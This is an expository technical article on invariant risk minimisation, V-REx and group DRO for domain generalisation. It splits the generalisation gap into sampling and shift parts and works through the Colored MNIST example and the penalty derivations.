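# Invariant risk minimisation, V-REx and variance penalties: do they reduce the generalisation gap?

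## Which gap between training and test performance is at stake?

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and variance risk extrapolation (V-REx) are methods for training a machine-learning model on data from several sources, such as hospitals or countries, to predict well on data from a source absent from training. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues introduced IRM in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), and *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) introduced V-REx. Each method adds a penalty to the ordinary training objective. V-REx penalises the variance of the model's average loss across sources, and IRM penalises the slope of that loss within each source. Both penalties resemble a term in an older theorem by Andreas Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil, which bounds a model's true error by its training error plus a term that grows with the variance of its losses on individual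 examples.

The gap between performance in training and performance in use can refer to two quantities with different causes. Maurer and Pontil's theorem concerns one of them, and IRM and V-REx mainly target the other, so the resemblance between the three methods does not show that they serve the same purpose.

### Risk, environments and tasks

A predictor $f$ takes an input $x$, such as a photograph, and outputs a guess at a label $y$, such as the name of an animal. A loss function $\ell$ scores each guess. In the simplest case the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The *risk* of $f$ on a distribution $P$ is its expected loss there:

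$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x),y)].$$

With the 0–1 loss, risk is the error rate. We can't compute it exactly because we don't have the whole distribution, but we can compute the *empirical risk*, the average loss on a sample of $n$ examples. *Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM) chooses the predictor with the lowest average loss on the pooled training data, with no penalty. It is the default way to train a model and the baseline for judging IRM and V-REx.

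An *environment*, or domain, is one source or condition of data collection, with its own distribution over inputs and labels. $R_e$ denotes the risk in environment $e$. We assume $m$ training environments with the same number of examples, so ERM on the pooled data minimises the mean of their empirical risks.

*Single-task learning* means learning one prediction task, such as naming the animal in a photograph, even if the photographs come from many environments. *Unleashing the Power of Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Dai and colleagues, 2024) defines multi-task learning as training on several tasks at once and measuring performance on each separately.

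IRM and V-REx, as discussed here, belong to the single-task case. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes the set-up, called domain generalisation. Training uses several datasets for the same task, each from a different environment, but no data from the test environment, not even unlabelled inputs.

### Splitting the difference

Let $\hat R(f)$ be the empirical risk on the training data, $\bar R(f)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_e R_e(f)$ the mean true risk over the training environments, and $R_{\text{test}}(f)$ the risk in the new environment. Adding and subtracting $\bar R(f)$ gives

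$$R_{\text{test}}(f)-\hat R(f)\;=\;\underbrace{\bar R(f)-\hat R(f)}_{\text{sampling gap}}\;+\;\underbrace{R_{\text{test}}(f)-\bar R(f)}_{\text{shift gap}}.$$

This is an identity, so it holds for every predictor and needs no assumptions.

The *sampling gap* exists because the training set is finite. If the predictor was fixed in advance, the gap comes only from chance in which examples were drawn. A trained predictor's empirical risk also tends to understate its true risk, because training selected $f$ for doing well on these particular examples. A model that memorises its training set is the extreme case. More examples from the same environments shrink this gap, at least for a model of fixed flexibility.

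The *shift gap* is the difference between two expectations, so it would remain even if every training environment supplied unlimited data. For a loss between 0 and $M$, a lemma used by Zheng (2026) in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* implies that the shift gap is at most $2\sqrt{2}M$ times the average distance between the test distribution and the training distributions, where distance is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ. This bound does not depend on the number of examples. More data can still affect the shift gap indirectly by changing which predictor training selects, but it is not guaranteed to reduce the gap.

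Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, trained a classifier to identify wild animals in photographs from ten fixed cameras in the American Southwest. They tested it on images that the same cameras took on other days and on images from nine cameras not used in training. Error was 19% at the known locations and 41% at the new ones. Both figures come from new images, so the difference of 22 percentage points estimates the shift gap alone. The mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so a change in how common each animal was probably does not explain the gap.

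Beery and her co-authors then varied the amount of data, using images cropped to the animal. Accuracy at the new locations was 80.6% with a quarter of the images from each training location, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. The first doubling raised accuracy by 2.4 points and the second by 0.4.

A shift gap can appear even when researchers try to prevent one. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the procedure that had produced the test images of ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, and ran existing classifiers on the 10,000 new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. They split this fall into parts in the same way as above. Chance could not account for it, because sampling error on 10,000 images is at most about one point either way at 95% confidence. Years of tuning on the old test set probably could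 not explain it either, because the classifiers kept nearly the same ranking and the later ones did not lose more accuracy than the earlier ones. The remaining explanation is a difference between the two distributions, despite the effort to make them identical.

More training environments should shrink the shift gap if the training and test environments are all random draws from one population, because the environments then act as a sample. In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) count the environments a learner must see before its error is acceptable on nearly all unseen ones, separately from the number of examples needed within one environment. The two are not interchangeable. *Rural Readiness* (2026) reduces the number of labelled examples that their procedure requires, but the number of environments still has to be large.

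The condition is strong, though. Arjovsky and his co-authors ask for low risk in the worst environment of a large set, without assuming random draws. That environment may be more extreme than any in training.

The phrase "generalisation gap" has no settled meaning in this literature, so a method can reduce the gap as one paper defines it without changing the gap as another defines it. Recht and colleagues use the phrase for sampling error. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) uses it for the shift gap, which is the risk in an unseen environment minus the risk on the training mixture. *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (2022) uses it for the whole difference between training loss and risk on unseen environments.

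### Cows, camels and what can shift

Arjovsky and colleagues use a thought experiment to explain why a predictor that works in several places can fail in a new one. They adapted it from a failure that Beery and her co-authors had shown with cows on a beach. A network is trained to tell cows from camels, using pictures in which most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. It reaches a low training error by labelling green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels, then fails on an easy picture of a cow on sand.

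The animal's shape is an *invariant feature* because its relation to the label is the same in every environment, while the landscape is a *spurious feature* because its relation to the label changes between environments. An *invariant predictor* uses only invariant features. Comparing environments can help tell the two kinds of feature apart. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass, and 90% in another's, the link between grass and cows is strong in both but varies, which suggests that grass is a spurious feature. ERM ordinarily pools and shuffles the photographs, which discards the information about how the link varies.

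The problem persisted in larger models. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 questions about images in which a misleading cue points to a wrong answer, such as an umbrella in sunshine when the question is about the weather. All 15 vision-language models they tested scored below the 40.7% expected from random guessing, but between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same benchmarks. They picked the questions from GPT-4o's mistakes, which makes that model's score look worse than it should, but o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also scored under 30%.

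A joint distribution factors as $P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)$, so two things can change between environments. Under *covariate shift* only the inputs change: new landscapes, new lighting, with the label depending on the input as before. The alternative is a change in $P(y\mid x)$ itself, which many papers call concept shift. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) gives a formula that divides a change in risk between the two. Let $Z_0(x)$ and $Z_1(x)$ be the expected loss at input $x$ under the old and the new dependence of label on input, and let $\mathbb{E}_0$ and $\mathbb{E}_1$ average over the old and the new inputs. Then

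$$\text{change in risk}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_1[Z_0]-\mathbb{E}_0[Z_0]}_{\text{covariate shift}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_1[Z_1-Z_0]}_{\text{change in } P(y\mid x)}.$$

Whether a case is covariate shift or a change in $P(y\mid x)$ depends on what counts as the input. A person who sees the whole photograph labels a cow a cow on grass or on sand, so the cow example is covariate shift if the input is the full image, but $P(y\mid x)$ changes if the input is only the background. Arjovsky and his co-authors concede that where people label what they see, $P(y\mid x)$ is often stable and ERM has a good chance of succeeding. To show ERM failing even with unlimited data, they needed a dataset in which no feature predicts the label perfectly.

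### Colored MNIST

They made one from MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, and called it Colored MNIST. The recipe has three steps:

1. Give each image a preliminary label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, the one the model has to predict, and it agrees with the digit's shape 75% of the time.
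3. Colour the digit red or green to match the *final* label, except that with some probability the colour is the wrong one. That probability is 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second, and 0.9 in the test environment.

Shape is the invariant feature here and colour is the spurious one. Colour can predict the training labels better than shape because it is based on the final label, after the random flips in step 2. It therefore carries information about those flips, which shape does not.

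The error rates of a predictor that uses only colour and of one that uses only shape follow directly from the recipe. The last row is for a predictor that guesses by coin toss.

| Predictor | Training env. 1 | Training env. 2 | Mean training risk | Test risk | Shift gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Shape only | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Coin toss | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

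ERM selects colour because its training error is 0.15, against 0.25 for shape. It still follows colour when the predictor can use both features. Shape and colour point to different labels in 32.5% of the training images, and in those images colour is right about 65% of the time ($0.85\times0.25=0.2125$, against $0.15\times0.75=0.1125$ for shape). The predictor with the fewest errors therefore follows colour whenever the two conflict, and so in every image. These error rates are true risks, with no sampling error, so more digits from the same two environments would only make ERM more likely to select colour, the wrong feature.

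ERM makes the wrong choice only because of which environments are in the pool. If the pool also included the third environment, with equal numbers of images from each, colour would mislead in 40% of the images, and ERM would select shape.

Most of the colour predictor's shift gap comes from a change in $P(y\mid x)$. The rest arises because shape and colour conflict more often in the test images (70% of them, up from 32.5% in training). If we take shape and colour together as the input and assume balanced classes, the formula above gives about 0.11 of the 0.75 gap from covariate shift and 0.64 from the change in $P(y\mid x)$. Colored MNIST is unusual in having such a change. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that in the other six datasets of their test suite, the environment changes the images but probably not the relation between image and label. Success on Colored MNIST would therefore not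 by itself predict success on the other six.

The coin toss has no shift gap and, on average, no sampling gap, but it is useless. Arjovsky and colleagues likewise observe that a regression using no features is perfectly invariant but predicts almost nothing. A penalty that favours equal performance everywhere can therefore close the gap by worsening training performance without improving test performance. Switching from colour to shape raises training risk by 0.10 and lowers test risk by 0.65. Switching from shape to the coin toss doubles test risk while the gap stays at zero.

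## How does V-REx penalise differences in risk between environments?

ERM selects colour in Colored MNIST, although the error rate from using colour differs between the training environments, which suggests that colour is unreliable. The error rate from using shape does not differ. V-REx adds a penalty for such differences. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, Krueger, Caballero and colleagues derive it by modifying an older method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which trains for the worst case instead of the average.

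### From mixtures to extrapolations

Group DRO supposes that the test data will be a mixture of the training environments in unknown proportions, and it minimises the risk on the worst such mixture. If $q_e$ is the share of environment $e$, the objective is

$$R_{\text{DRO}}(f)=\max_{q_e\ge 0,\ \sum_e q_e=1}\ \sum_e q_e R_e(f)=\max_e R_e(f).$$

The second equality holds because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, so the worst mixture puts all its weight on one environment.

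Group DRO works well when one of the training groups already contains the shift. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds on water or land backgrounds. Bird and background usually match, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. They made each combination of bird and background a separate group, so a classifier that relies on the background has a high loss on two of the four groups. Accuracy on the worst group was 60.0% with ordinary training and 84.6% with group DRO plus a strong penalty on large network weights.

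The environments of Colored MNIST contain no such group. In any mixture of the two, colour gives the wrong label for between 10% and 20% of the images. Its worst-case error is therefore 20%, compared with 25% for shape, so group DRO selects colour, as ERM does. Putting the wrongly coloured images in a separate group would fix this, but only someone who already suspected colour would think of it. More generally, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a predictor that minimises the worst training risk is also a stationary point of some average of the environment risks with non-negative weights. If relying on the spurious feature lowers every such average, training for the worst case doesn't help.

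Krueger and his co-authors therefore allow negative weights. Their first method, minimax risk extrapolation (MM-REx), lets each weight go down to a minimum $q_{\min}$, which the user chooses:

$$R_{\text{MM-REx}}(f)=\max_{q_e\ge q_{\min},\ \sum_e q_e=1}\ \sum_e q_e R_e(f)=(1-m\,q_{\min})\max_e R_e(f)+q_{\min}\sum_e R_e(f).$$

The maximum gives weight $q_{\min}$ to every environment except the one with the highest risk, which gets the rest. Setting $q_{\min}=1/m$ forces equal weights and recovers ERM, while $q_{\min}=0$ recovers group DRO. When $q_{\min}$ is negative, the objective covers combinations outside the range of the training environments.

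Colored MNIST shows what a negative weight means. If environment 1 has weight $q$ and environment 2 has weight $1-q$, colour predicts the wrong label with probability $0.2q+0.1(1-q)=0.1+0.1q$. Weights between 0 and 1 cover the range from 0.1 to 0.2, but $q=8$, which puts $-7$ on environment 2, gives 0.9, exactly the probability in the test environment. The test environment therefore lies on the line through the two training environments, far outside the segment between them.

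MM-REx switches from colour to shape with less extrapolation than that. Its objective is $0.2-0.1\,q_{\min}$ for the colour predictor and 0.25 for the shape predictor, so it selects shape once $q_{\min}$ is below $-0.5$. At that value, colour is wrong 25% of the time in the worst extrapolated environment, as often as shape.

Some extrapolations do not correspond to any possible environment. With $q_{\min}=-7$, the permitted weights also include $-7$ on environment 1 and 8 on environment 2, which would make colour wrong with probability $-0.6$. Krueger and his co-authors accept this and interpret an example with negative probability as one with positive probability whose loss has its sign reversed, so the model is penalised for predicting it well.

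### The variance penalty

V-REx replaces the maximum with a penalty on the variance of the risks:

$$R_{\text{V-REx}}(f)=\bar R(f)+\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(f),\qquad \mathrm{Var}(f)=\frac1m\sum_e\big(R_e(f)-\bar R(f)\big)^2 .$$

The paper adds $\beta$ times the variance to the *sum* of the risks instead of their mean, so its $\beta$ equals $m\lambda$. With $\lambda=0$ the method is ERM. Krueger and colleagues found V-REx "simpler, stabler, and more effective" than MM-REx, and suspect this is because its objective is smoother. The weights in MM-REx depend on which environment has the highest risk. When the risks are close, that environment can change from one training step to the next, which abruptly changes the direction of the update. The variance is smooth even where the risks are equal.

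Penalising the variance amounts to penalising the differences between pairs of environments. Expanding the square in the average over all ordered pairs gives

$$\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_i\sum_j (R_i-R_j)^2=\frac{2}{m}\sum_i R_i^2-2\bar R^2=2\,\mathrm{Var}.$$

The variance is therefore half the mean squared difference between two risks, counting each environment's zero difference from itself.

*Risk Variance Penalization* (2020) objects that V-REx "is not derived under the framework of risk extrapolation". With two environments the connection is close, because both objectives are mean risk plus a penalty on the difference in risk:

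$$\text{MM-REx: }\ \bar R+\big(\tfrac12-q_{\min}\big)\,|R_1-R_2|,\qquad \text{V-REx: }\ \bar R+\tfrac{\lambda}{4}\,(R_1-R_2)^2 .$$

The correspondence between V-REx and MM-REx is looser with three or more environments. If the risks are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, MM-REx with a negative $q_{\min}$ gives the first two the same negative weight, while V-REx reduces the weight on the first and gives the second the same weight as ERM. Both methods still force the risks to be exactly equal in the limit as the penalty grows. The objection seems right about the derivation, because V-REx is a smooth substitute for MM-REx and the worst-case guarantee does not automatically carry over to it.

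The colour predictor has risks of 0.20 and 0.10, so its mean risk is 0.15 and its variance is $0.05^2=0.0025$. The shape predictor has mean risk 0.25 and variance 0. The shape predictor has the lower V-REx objective when $0.15+0.0025\lambda>0.25$, which means $\lambda>40$, or $\beta>80$ in the paper's convention. The table gives the value of each objective, and the lowest value in each row is best.

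| Objective | Colour | Shape | Coin toss | Selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.50 | Colour |
| Group DRO | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 | Colour |
| MM-REx, $q_{\min}=-1$ | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 | Shape |
| V-REx, $\lambda=20$ | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 | Colour |
| V-REx, $\lambda=100$ | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.50 | Shape |

The coin toss never minimises the V-REx objective, however large $\lambda$ is, because its variance is no lower than that of shape and its mean risk is twice as high.

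A threshold of 40 applies only to a straight choice between colour and shape, and a model can also blend them. Suppose it follows colour in a fraction $t$ of the images where the two conflict, and shape in the rest. Its risks are $0.25-0.05t$ and $0.25-0.15t$, and the V-REx objective becomes

$$0.25-0.1\,t+0.0025\,\lambda\,t^2 .$$

For $\lambda\ge20$ the minimum is at $t=20/\lambda$. At $\lambda=40$ the best predictor follows colour in half of the conflicts, and its test error is 0.575, which is worse than chance. At $\lambda=1000$ it follows colour in 2% of them, and its test error is 0.263. V-REx therefore relies on colour less as $\lambda$ grows but never stops using it entirely, while MM-REx stops once $q_{\min}$ is below $-0.5$. Squared penalties usually differ from absolute ones in this way because they become very weak near zero.

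The penalty strength needed also depends on how much the environments differ. If colour were wrong for 14% of the images in one environment and 16% in the other, the mean risk of relying on colour would still be 0.15, but the variance would fall to 0.0001 and the threshold would rise from 40 to 1000. If the two rates were equal, no penalty would be large enough. Differences this small occur in *Understanding Domain Generalization* (Qiao and Low, 2024), which splits two image datasets into environments where the strength of the spurious correlation differs by less than 2 percentage points, compared with 10 in Colored MNIST.

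The right $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the loss too, so 40 can't be carried over to a model trained with a loss other than the 0–1 error. In practice, researchers tune it. V-REx is still a common baseline. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026), which looks for directions inside language models that represent particular concepts, starts the V-REx penalty weight at 1 and later raises it to a tuned value.

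### Negative weights in the gradient

Neural networks learn by gradient descent: each step changes the parameters $\theta$ in the direction that lowers the objective fastest. The gradient of V-REx shows how much each environment contributes to that direction. Differentiating the objective gives

$$\nabla_\theta R_{\text{V-REx}}=\frac1m\sum_e\nabla_\theta R_e+\frac{2\lambda}{m}\sum_e (R_e-\bar R)\,(\nabla_\theta R_e-\nabla_\theta\bar R).$$

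The terms with $\nabla_\theta\bar R$ cancel because the deviations from the mean add up to zero. What remains is

$$\nabla_\theta R_{\text{V-REx}}=\frac1m\sum_e w_e\,\nabla_\theta R_e,\qquad w_e=1+2\lambda\,(R_e-\bar R).$$

ERM gives every environment a weight of 1. V-REx gives more weight to environments with above-average risk and less to those with below-average risk. The weight turns negative when an environment's risk is more than $1/(2\lambda)$ below the mean. Qiao and Low, who derive the same formula, write that the sign flips for any environment with below-average risk. This is slightly too strong, but nearly true at the penalty strengths they describe as typical of the better models, where $\lambda$ is above 100 and the threshold is less than 0.005 below the mean.

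At $\lambda=40$ the colour predictor has weights of $1+80\times0.05=5$ in environment 1 and $1-80\times0.05=-3$ in environment 2. The negative weight pushes training to *raise* the loss in the environment where the model does best. (The 0–1 error has no useful gradient, so real training uses a smooth substitute such as cross-entropy, which changes the numbers but not the formula.) Group DRO can't do this. *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (2022) points out that Group DRO's updates always combine the environments' gradients with non-negative weights, while a V-REx update can fall outside all such combinations.

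This means that V-REx still extrapolates, although it seemed not to. Divided by $m$, the weights 5 and $-3$ become 2.5 and $-1.5$, which add up to 1. By the formula for mixtures, they correspond to an environment where colour is wrong 35% of the time. A V-REx step from the colour predictor is therefore the same as an ordinary training step in that environment, which exists nowhere in the data. Shape is the better feature there, so the step moves the model towards shape. As the model relies less on colour, the two risks approach each other and the weights move back towards 1. When the model follows colour in half of the conflicts, the weights are 3 and $-1$, which correspond to an environment where colour is wrong 25% of the time. Colour and shape are then equally good, and training stops. This is the half-and-half predictor found above for $\lambda=40$.

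Krueger and his co-authors want the negative weights because they discourage the model from using colour at all. Colour helps more in environment 2 than in environment 1, so a model that uses it will do better in environment 2, and the negative weight pushes against that advantage. Qiao and Low hypothesise that the negative weight could also make a network unlearn mislabelled images it has memorised from one environment, since memorising them lowers the risk only there.

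### Does equal risk only make the better environment worse?

One objection to V-REx is that it can equalise the risks by raising the lower one without reducing the higher one. In Colored MNIST, predicting from shape instead of colour raises the error from 0.20 to 0.25 in environment 1, despite its weight of 5, and from 0.10 to 0.25 in environment 2.

Research on fairness in machine learning has the same problem, because one common definition of a fair classifier requires equal error rates for different groups of people. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) uses the term "levelling down" for when a classifier meets this definition by becoming less accurate for the group it served best, or for everyone. In cancer screening, that could mean missing more cancers in one group so that its error rate matches another group's.

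Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, prove that equal risk has this cost in general. Let $f^*$ be a predictor that minimises the worst group risk and that no other predictor beats for one group without doing worse for another. Let $f_{\text{eq}}$ be any predictor with equal risk in all groups. Then for every group $g$,

$$R_g(f_{\text{eq}})\ \ge\ \max_{g'}R_{g'}(f^*)\ \ge\ R_g(f^*).$$

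Requiring equal risk across groups gives no group a lower risk than minimising the worst group's risk would. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020) show this in *Minimax Group Fairness* by constructing an optimal equal-error predictor. They find the predictor with the lowest worst-group error, then artificially raise the error of every group below that level to match it. They recommend minimising the worst group's error instead, which is the group DRO objective.

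All of this is true of Colored MNIST. If the groups are the environments, $f^*$ uses colour and the best equal-risk predictor uses shape. The theorem correctly ranks colour above shape in every training environment, but colour has an error of 0.90 in the test environment.

Krueger and colleagues reply that fairness research treats equal risk as the goal, whereas they use it as a means of generalising to new environments. I think this answers the objection as stated, because the two fields are concerned with different populations.

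The groups in a fairness problem are the people the classifier will serve, so worse predictions for a group directly harm its members. Training environments in domain generalisation mainly provide evidence about environments the model has not yet encountered.

Whether switching from colour to shape reduces error depends on how much the new environment differs from the training ones. If colour is wrong with probability $p$, the colour predictor has error $p$ and the shape predictor 0.25, so switching helps only if $p$ exceeds 0.25. In a new environment like the two in training, V-REx only lowers accuracy. Krueger et al. accept this trade-off, arguing that similar risks across training environments matter more than low training risk only when the environment changes a lot.

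They also give an example with no spurious feature, where only the mix of inputs changes. A model must label each input A or B without being able to tell which it is. Suppose that labelling a B input as A has a loss of 1, labelling an A input as B has a loss of 3, and A inputs make up 40% of one training environment and 60% of the other. ERM and group DRO both answer A every time, with risks of 0.6 and 0.4. To equalise the risks, the model must answer B a quarter of the time, which gives a risk of 0.75 whatever the mix. Risk again rises in both training environments, but the worst possible risk falls from 1 (when every input is B) to 0.75. Equalising the risks gives a lower risk than always answering A only if A inputs fall below 25%.

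The objection still applies when the risks differ for a reason unrelated to spurious features. If one hospital's scans are blurrier than another's, the best available predictor will make more errors there, and V-REx will push it to do worse on the clear scans without improving its predictions at a third hospital. The variance is computed from the risks alone, so it is the same whether a gap comes from a misleading feature or from harder images. The paper's proofs that equal risks identify the causes of the label exclude this case by assuming that the label is equally predictable in every environment. The paper also reports that V-REx does poorly when the amount of label noise varies between environments.

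## Is the IRM penalty also a variance penalty?

V-REx compares only the average loss, or risk, of each environment, whereas IRM compares the classifiers that would work best in each. IRM's practical form, IRMv1, penalises the squared slope of each environment's risk. This penalty includes the variance of the slopes rather than of the risks, and either variance can be large when the other is zero.

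### One classifier for every environment

Arjovsky and colleagues split a predictor into a representation $\Phi$, which turns an input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. IRM looks for features on which a single classifier is optimal in every training environment:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e.$$

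With squared loss or cross-entropy, the expected label given the features determines the best classifier. The constraint then requires $\mathbb{E}[y\mid\Phi(x)=h]$ to be the same in every environment, for each feature value $h$ that occurs in all of them. In Colored MNIST, shape satisfies this constraint because it is equally reliable in both training environments. Colour's reliability differs between them, so the expected label given colour also differs, which violates the constraint.

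IRM can detect colour only with a loss that depends on the classifier's confidence. Under the 0–1 error, the best classifier on colour alone follows the colour in both environments, so colour would pass IRM's test. V-REx, by contrast, can detect colour from error rates.

The problem has two levels because each constraint contains its own optimisation. Checking a single candidate $\Phi$ means finding the best classifier in every environment, which is impractical when $\Phi$ is a neural network that changes at each training step. Arjovsky and his co-authors therefore replace the constraints with a penalty on how far $w$ is from optimal in each environment.

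### From optimal classifiers to a squared slope

An obvious penalty is the squared distance between $w$ and the environment's own best classifier. *Invariant Risk Minimization* uses a small regression problem to show why this penalty fails. The input $x_1$ has variance $\sigma^2$, the label is $y=x_1+\text{noise}$ with noise variance $\sigma^2$, and a second input is $x_2=y+\text{noise}$ with noise variance 1. The two environments have $\sigma^2=10$ and $\sigma^2=20$. Regressing $y$ on $x_1$ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both. Regressing on both inputs gives coefficients of $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ on $x_1$ and $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ on $x_2$, which change with the environment, so $x_2$ is the spurious feature.

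Now let the features be $(x_1, c\,x_2)$ and the classifier $w=(1,0)$. The right value of $c$ is 0, which removes $x_2$. For any other $c$, the squared distance from $w$ to the best classifier is

$$\Big(\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1}\Big)^2\Big(1+\frac{1}{c^2}\Big).$$

This is zero when $c$ is exactly 0, because only $x_1$ is left, but it goes to infinity as $c$ approaches 0. Gradient descent would therefore move away from the right answer. (The paper says that the penalty approaches zero for large $c$. By this formula it approaches 0.83 when $\sigma^2=10$, but it does keep falling as $c$ grows, which is the problem.)

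The trouble comes from inverting a matrix to find the best classifier. The *normal equations* avoid this. They state that a linear classifier minimises squared loss exactly when the average product of its error with each feature is zero. The second penalty is the squared length of the violation:

$$\big\|\,\mathbb{E}_e[\Phi(x)^\top(\Phi(x)w-y)]\,\big\|^2 .$$

In the same regression problem it equals $c^2\sigma^4$, a smooth curve with its minimum at $c=0$.

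The penalty can still be shrunk to almost nothing without making the model any more invariant, because multiplying the features by a small number $\gamma$ and dividing $w$ by $\gamma$ leaves every prediction unchanged but multiplies the penalty by $\gamma^2$. Fixing $w$ in advance prevents this. It loses no generality, because an invertible change of features can turn any non-zero linear classifier into any other.

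If $w$ can be any fixed vector, it can be $(1,0,\dots,0)$, which uses only the first feature. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that one feature is indeed enough for linear predictors with convex, differentiable risks. A predictor with coefficients $v$ comes from some representation with a classifier that is optimal in every environment if and only if

$$v^\top\nabla R_e(v)=0\quad\text{for every } e.$$

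The left side is the slope of the risk with respect to a factor that multiplies all the predictions, measured at a factor of 1. If a classifier is optimal on its features, rescaling its predictions cannot lower the risk, so the slope is zero. Conversely, if the slope is zero in every environment and the prediction itself is treated as the only feature, the multiplier 1 is the best classifier on that feature in every environment, because the risk is convex.

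IRMv1 applies this test to any predictor $f$, including a neural network, for which the proof no longer holds. It multiplies the output by a dummy scale $w$, fixed at 1, and penalises the slope:

$$R_{\text{IRMv1}}(f)=\bar R(f)+\lambda\,\frac1m\sum_e g_e^2,\qquad g_e=\frac{d}{dw}R_e(w f)\Big|_{w=1}.$$

The paper sums both the risks and the squared slopes, so dividing by $m$ leaves its $\lambda$ unchanged. With cross-entropy, $w$ multiplies the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. The slope is positive in environments where the model is overconfident and negative where it is underconfident.

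Training estimates $g_e$ from a batch of examples. Squaring a noisy estimate gives too large a value on average, because the expected square is the true square plus the estimate's sampling variance. Arjovsky and colleagues avoid this by multiplying two estimates from separate batches. The IRM baseline in *Do You CARE to Generalize?* does the same by splitting each environment's examples into those at even and odd positions. Without this correction, IRMv1 would also penalise the variance of the slopes of individual examples.

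### A variance of slopes

The mean of a set of squares equals the square of their mean plus their variance. Applied to the slopes, with mean $\bar g$, this gives

$$\frac1m\sum_e g_e^2=\bar g^{\,2}+\frac1m\sum_e(g_e-\bar g)^2 .$$

The first term is the squared slope of the mean risk, and the second is the variance of the slopes across environments. The first term is zero whenever rescaling the predictions cannot lower the mean risk. This is true at an ERM solution whose scale is unconstrained, so the IRMv1 penalty there equals the variance of the slopes.

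Elsewhere the first term matters. V-REx compares the environments with one another, whereas IRMv1 compares each environment with its own best scale. With a single environment, the V-REx penalty is always zero but the IRMv1 penalty usually isn't. Another method, IGA, penalises only the spread of gradients across environments, using the gradients with respect to all of the model's parameters instead of one dummy scale.

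An example with a single spurious feature shows how close IRMv1 and V-REx can be. Let $x$ (colour) and $y$ (label) each be $+1$ or $-1$, equally often, with a correlation of 0.8 in one environment and 0.6 in the other. The prediction is $bx$ and the loss is $\tfrac12(y-bx)^2$. If $c_e$ is the correlation, then

$$R_e=\tfrac12(1+b^2)-c_e b,\qquad g_e=b^2-c_e b .$$

ERM chooses $b=0.7$, where the slopes are $-0.07$ and $0.07$ and the risks are 0.185 and 0.325. The mean squared slope and the variance of the risks both equal $0.07^2=0.0049$.

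Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, derive both penalties for any single feature with squared loss, and their formulas explain the match. The risk minus the slope is

$$R_e-g_e=\tfrac12\mathbb{E}_e[y^2]-\tfrac12 b^2\,\mathbb{E}_e[x^2].$$

If the mean squared label and the mean squared input are the same in every environment, then at any given $b$ the risk and the slope differ by the same amount in every environment, so they have the same variance. The two variances also match on Colored MNIST for a predictor that uses only colour and is trained with cross-entropy, where both are about 0.0075 at the pooled optimum. This may be why the two methods perform similarly on that dataset.

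Even in this example, the full penalties agree only at $b=0.7$ and $b=0$, because IRMv1 adds the squared mean slope, $b^2(b-0.7)^2$. The V-REx solution, $b=0.7/(1+0.02\lambda)$, shrinks smoothly as $\lambda$ grows and reaches 0.35 at $\lambda=50$. The IRMv1 objective has a minimum between 0.685 and 0.7 at every $\lambda>0$, and a second one near zero when $\lambda$ is large. The second becomes lower at about $\lambda=50$, where the best $b$ jumps from 0.685 to 0.015. Gradient descent with small steps from $b=0.7$ never reaches the second minimum, because the penalty rises as $b$ falls from about 0.685 to 0.365. Wang and colleagues predict a similar contrast for a slightly richer model, with V-REx shrinking a spurious feature gradually and IRM sometimes dropping it abruptly.

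### IRM as total variation

Lai and Wang (2024), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model*, instead interpret the penalty in terms of total variation, which is the size of a function's slope added up over its whole domain. Image-processing methods penalise total variation to remove noise while keeping sharp edges. Lai and Wang treat risk as a function of the classifier and assume that each environment $e$ corresponds to a classifier $w(e)$, so changing the environment means moving along $w$. The average squared slope over environments then becomes $\mathbb{E}_w\big[|\nabla_w R|^2\big]$, which they call a TV-$\ell_2$ model, although total variation in the strict sense uses the slope without the square.

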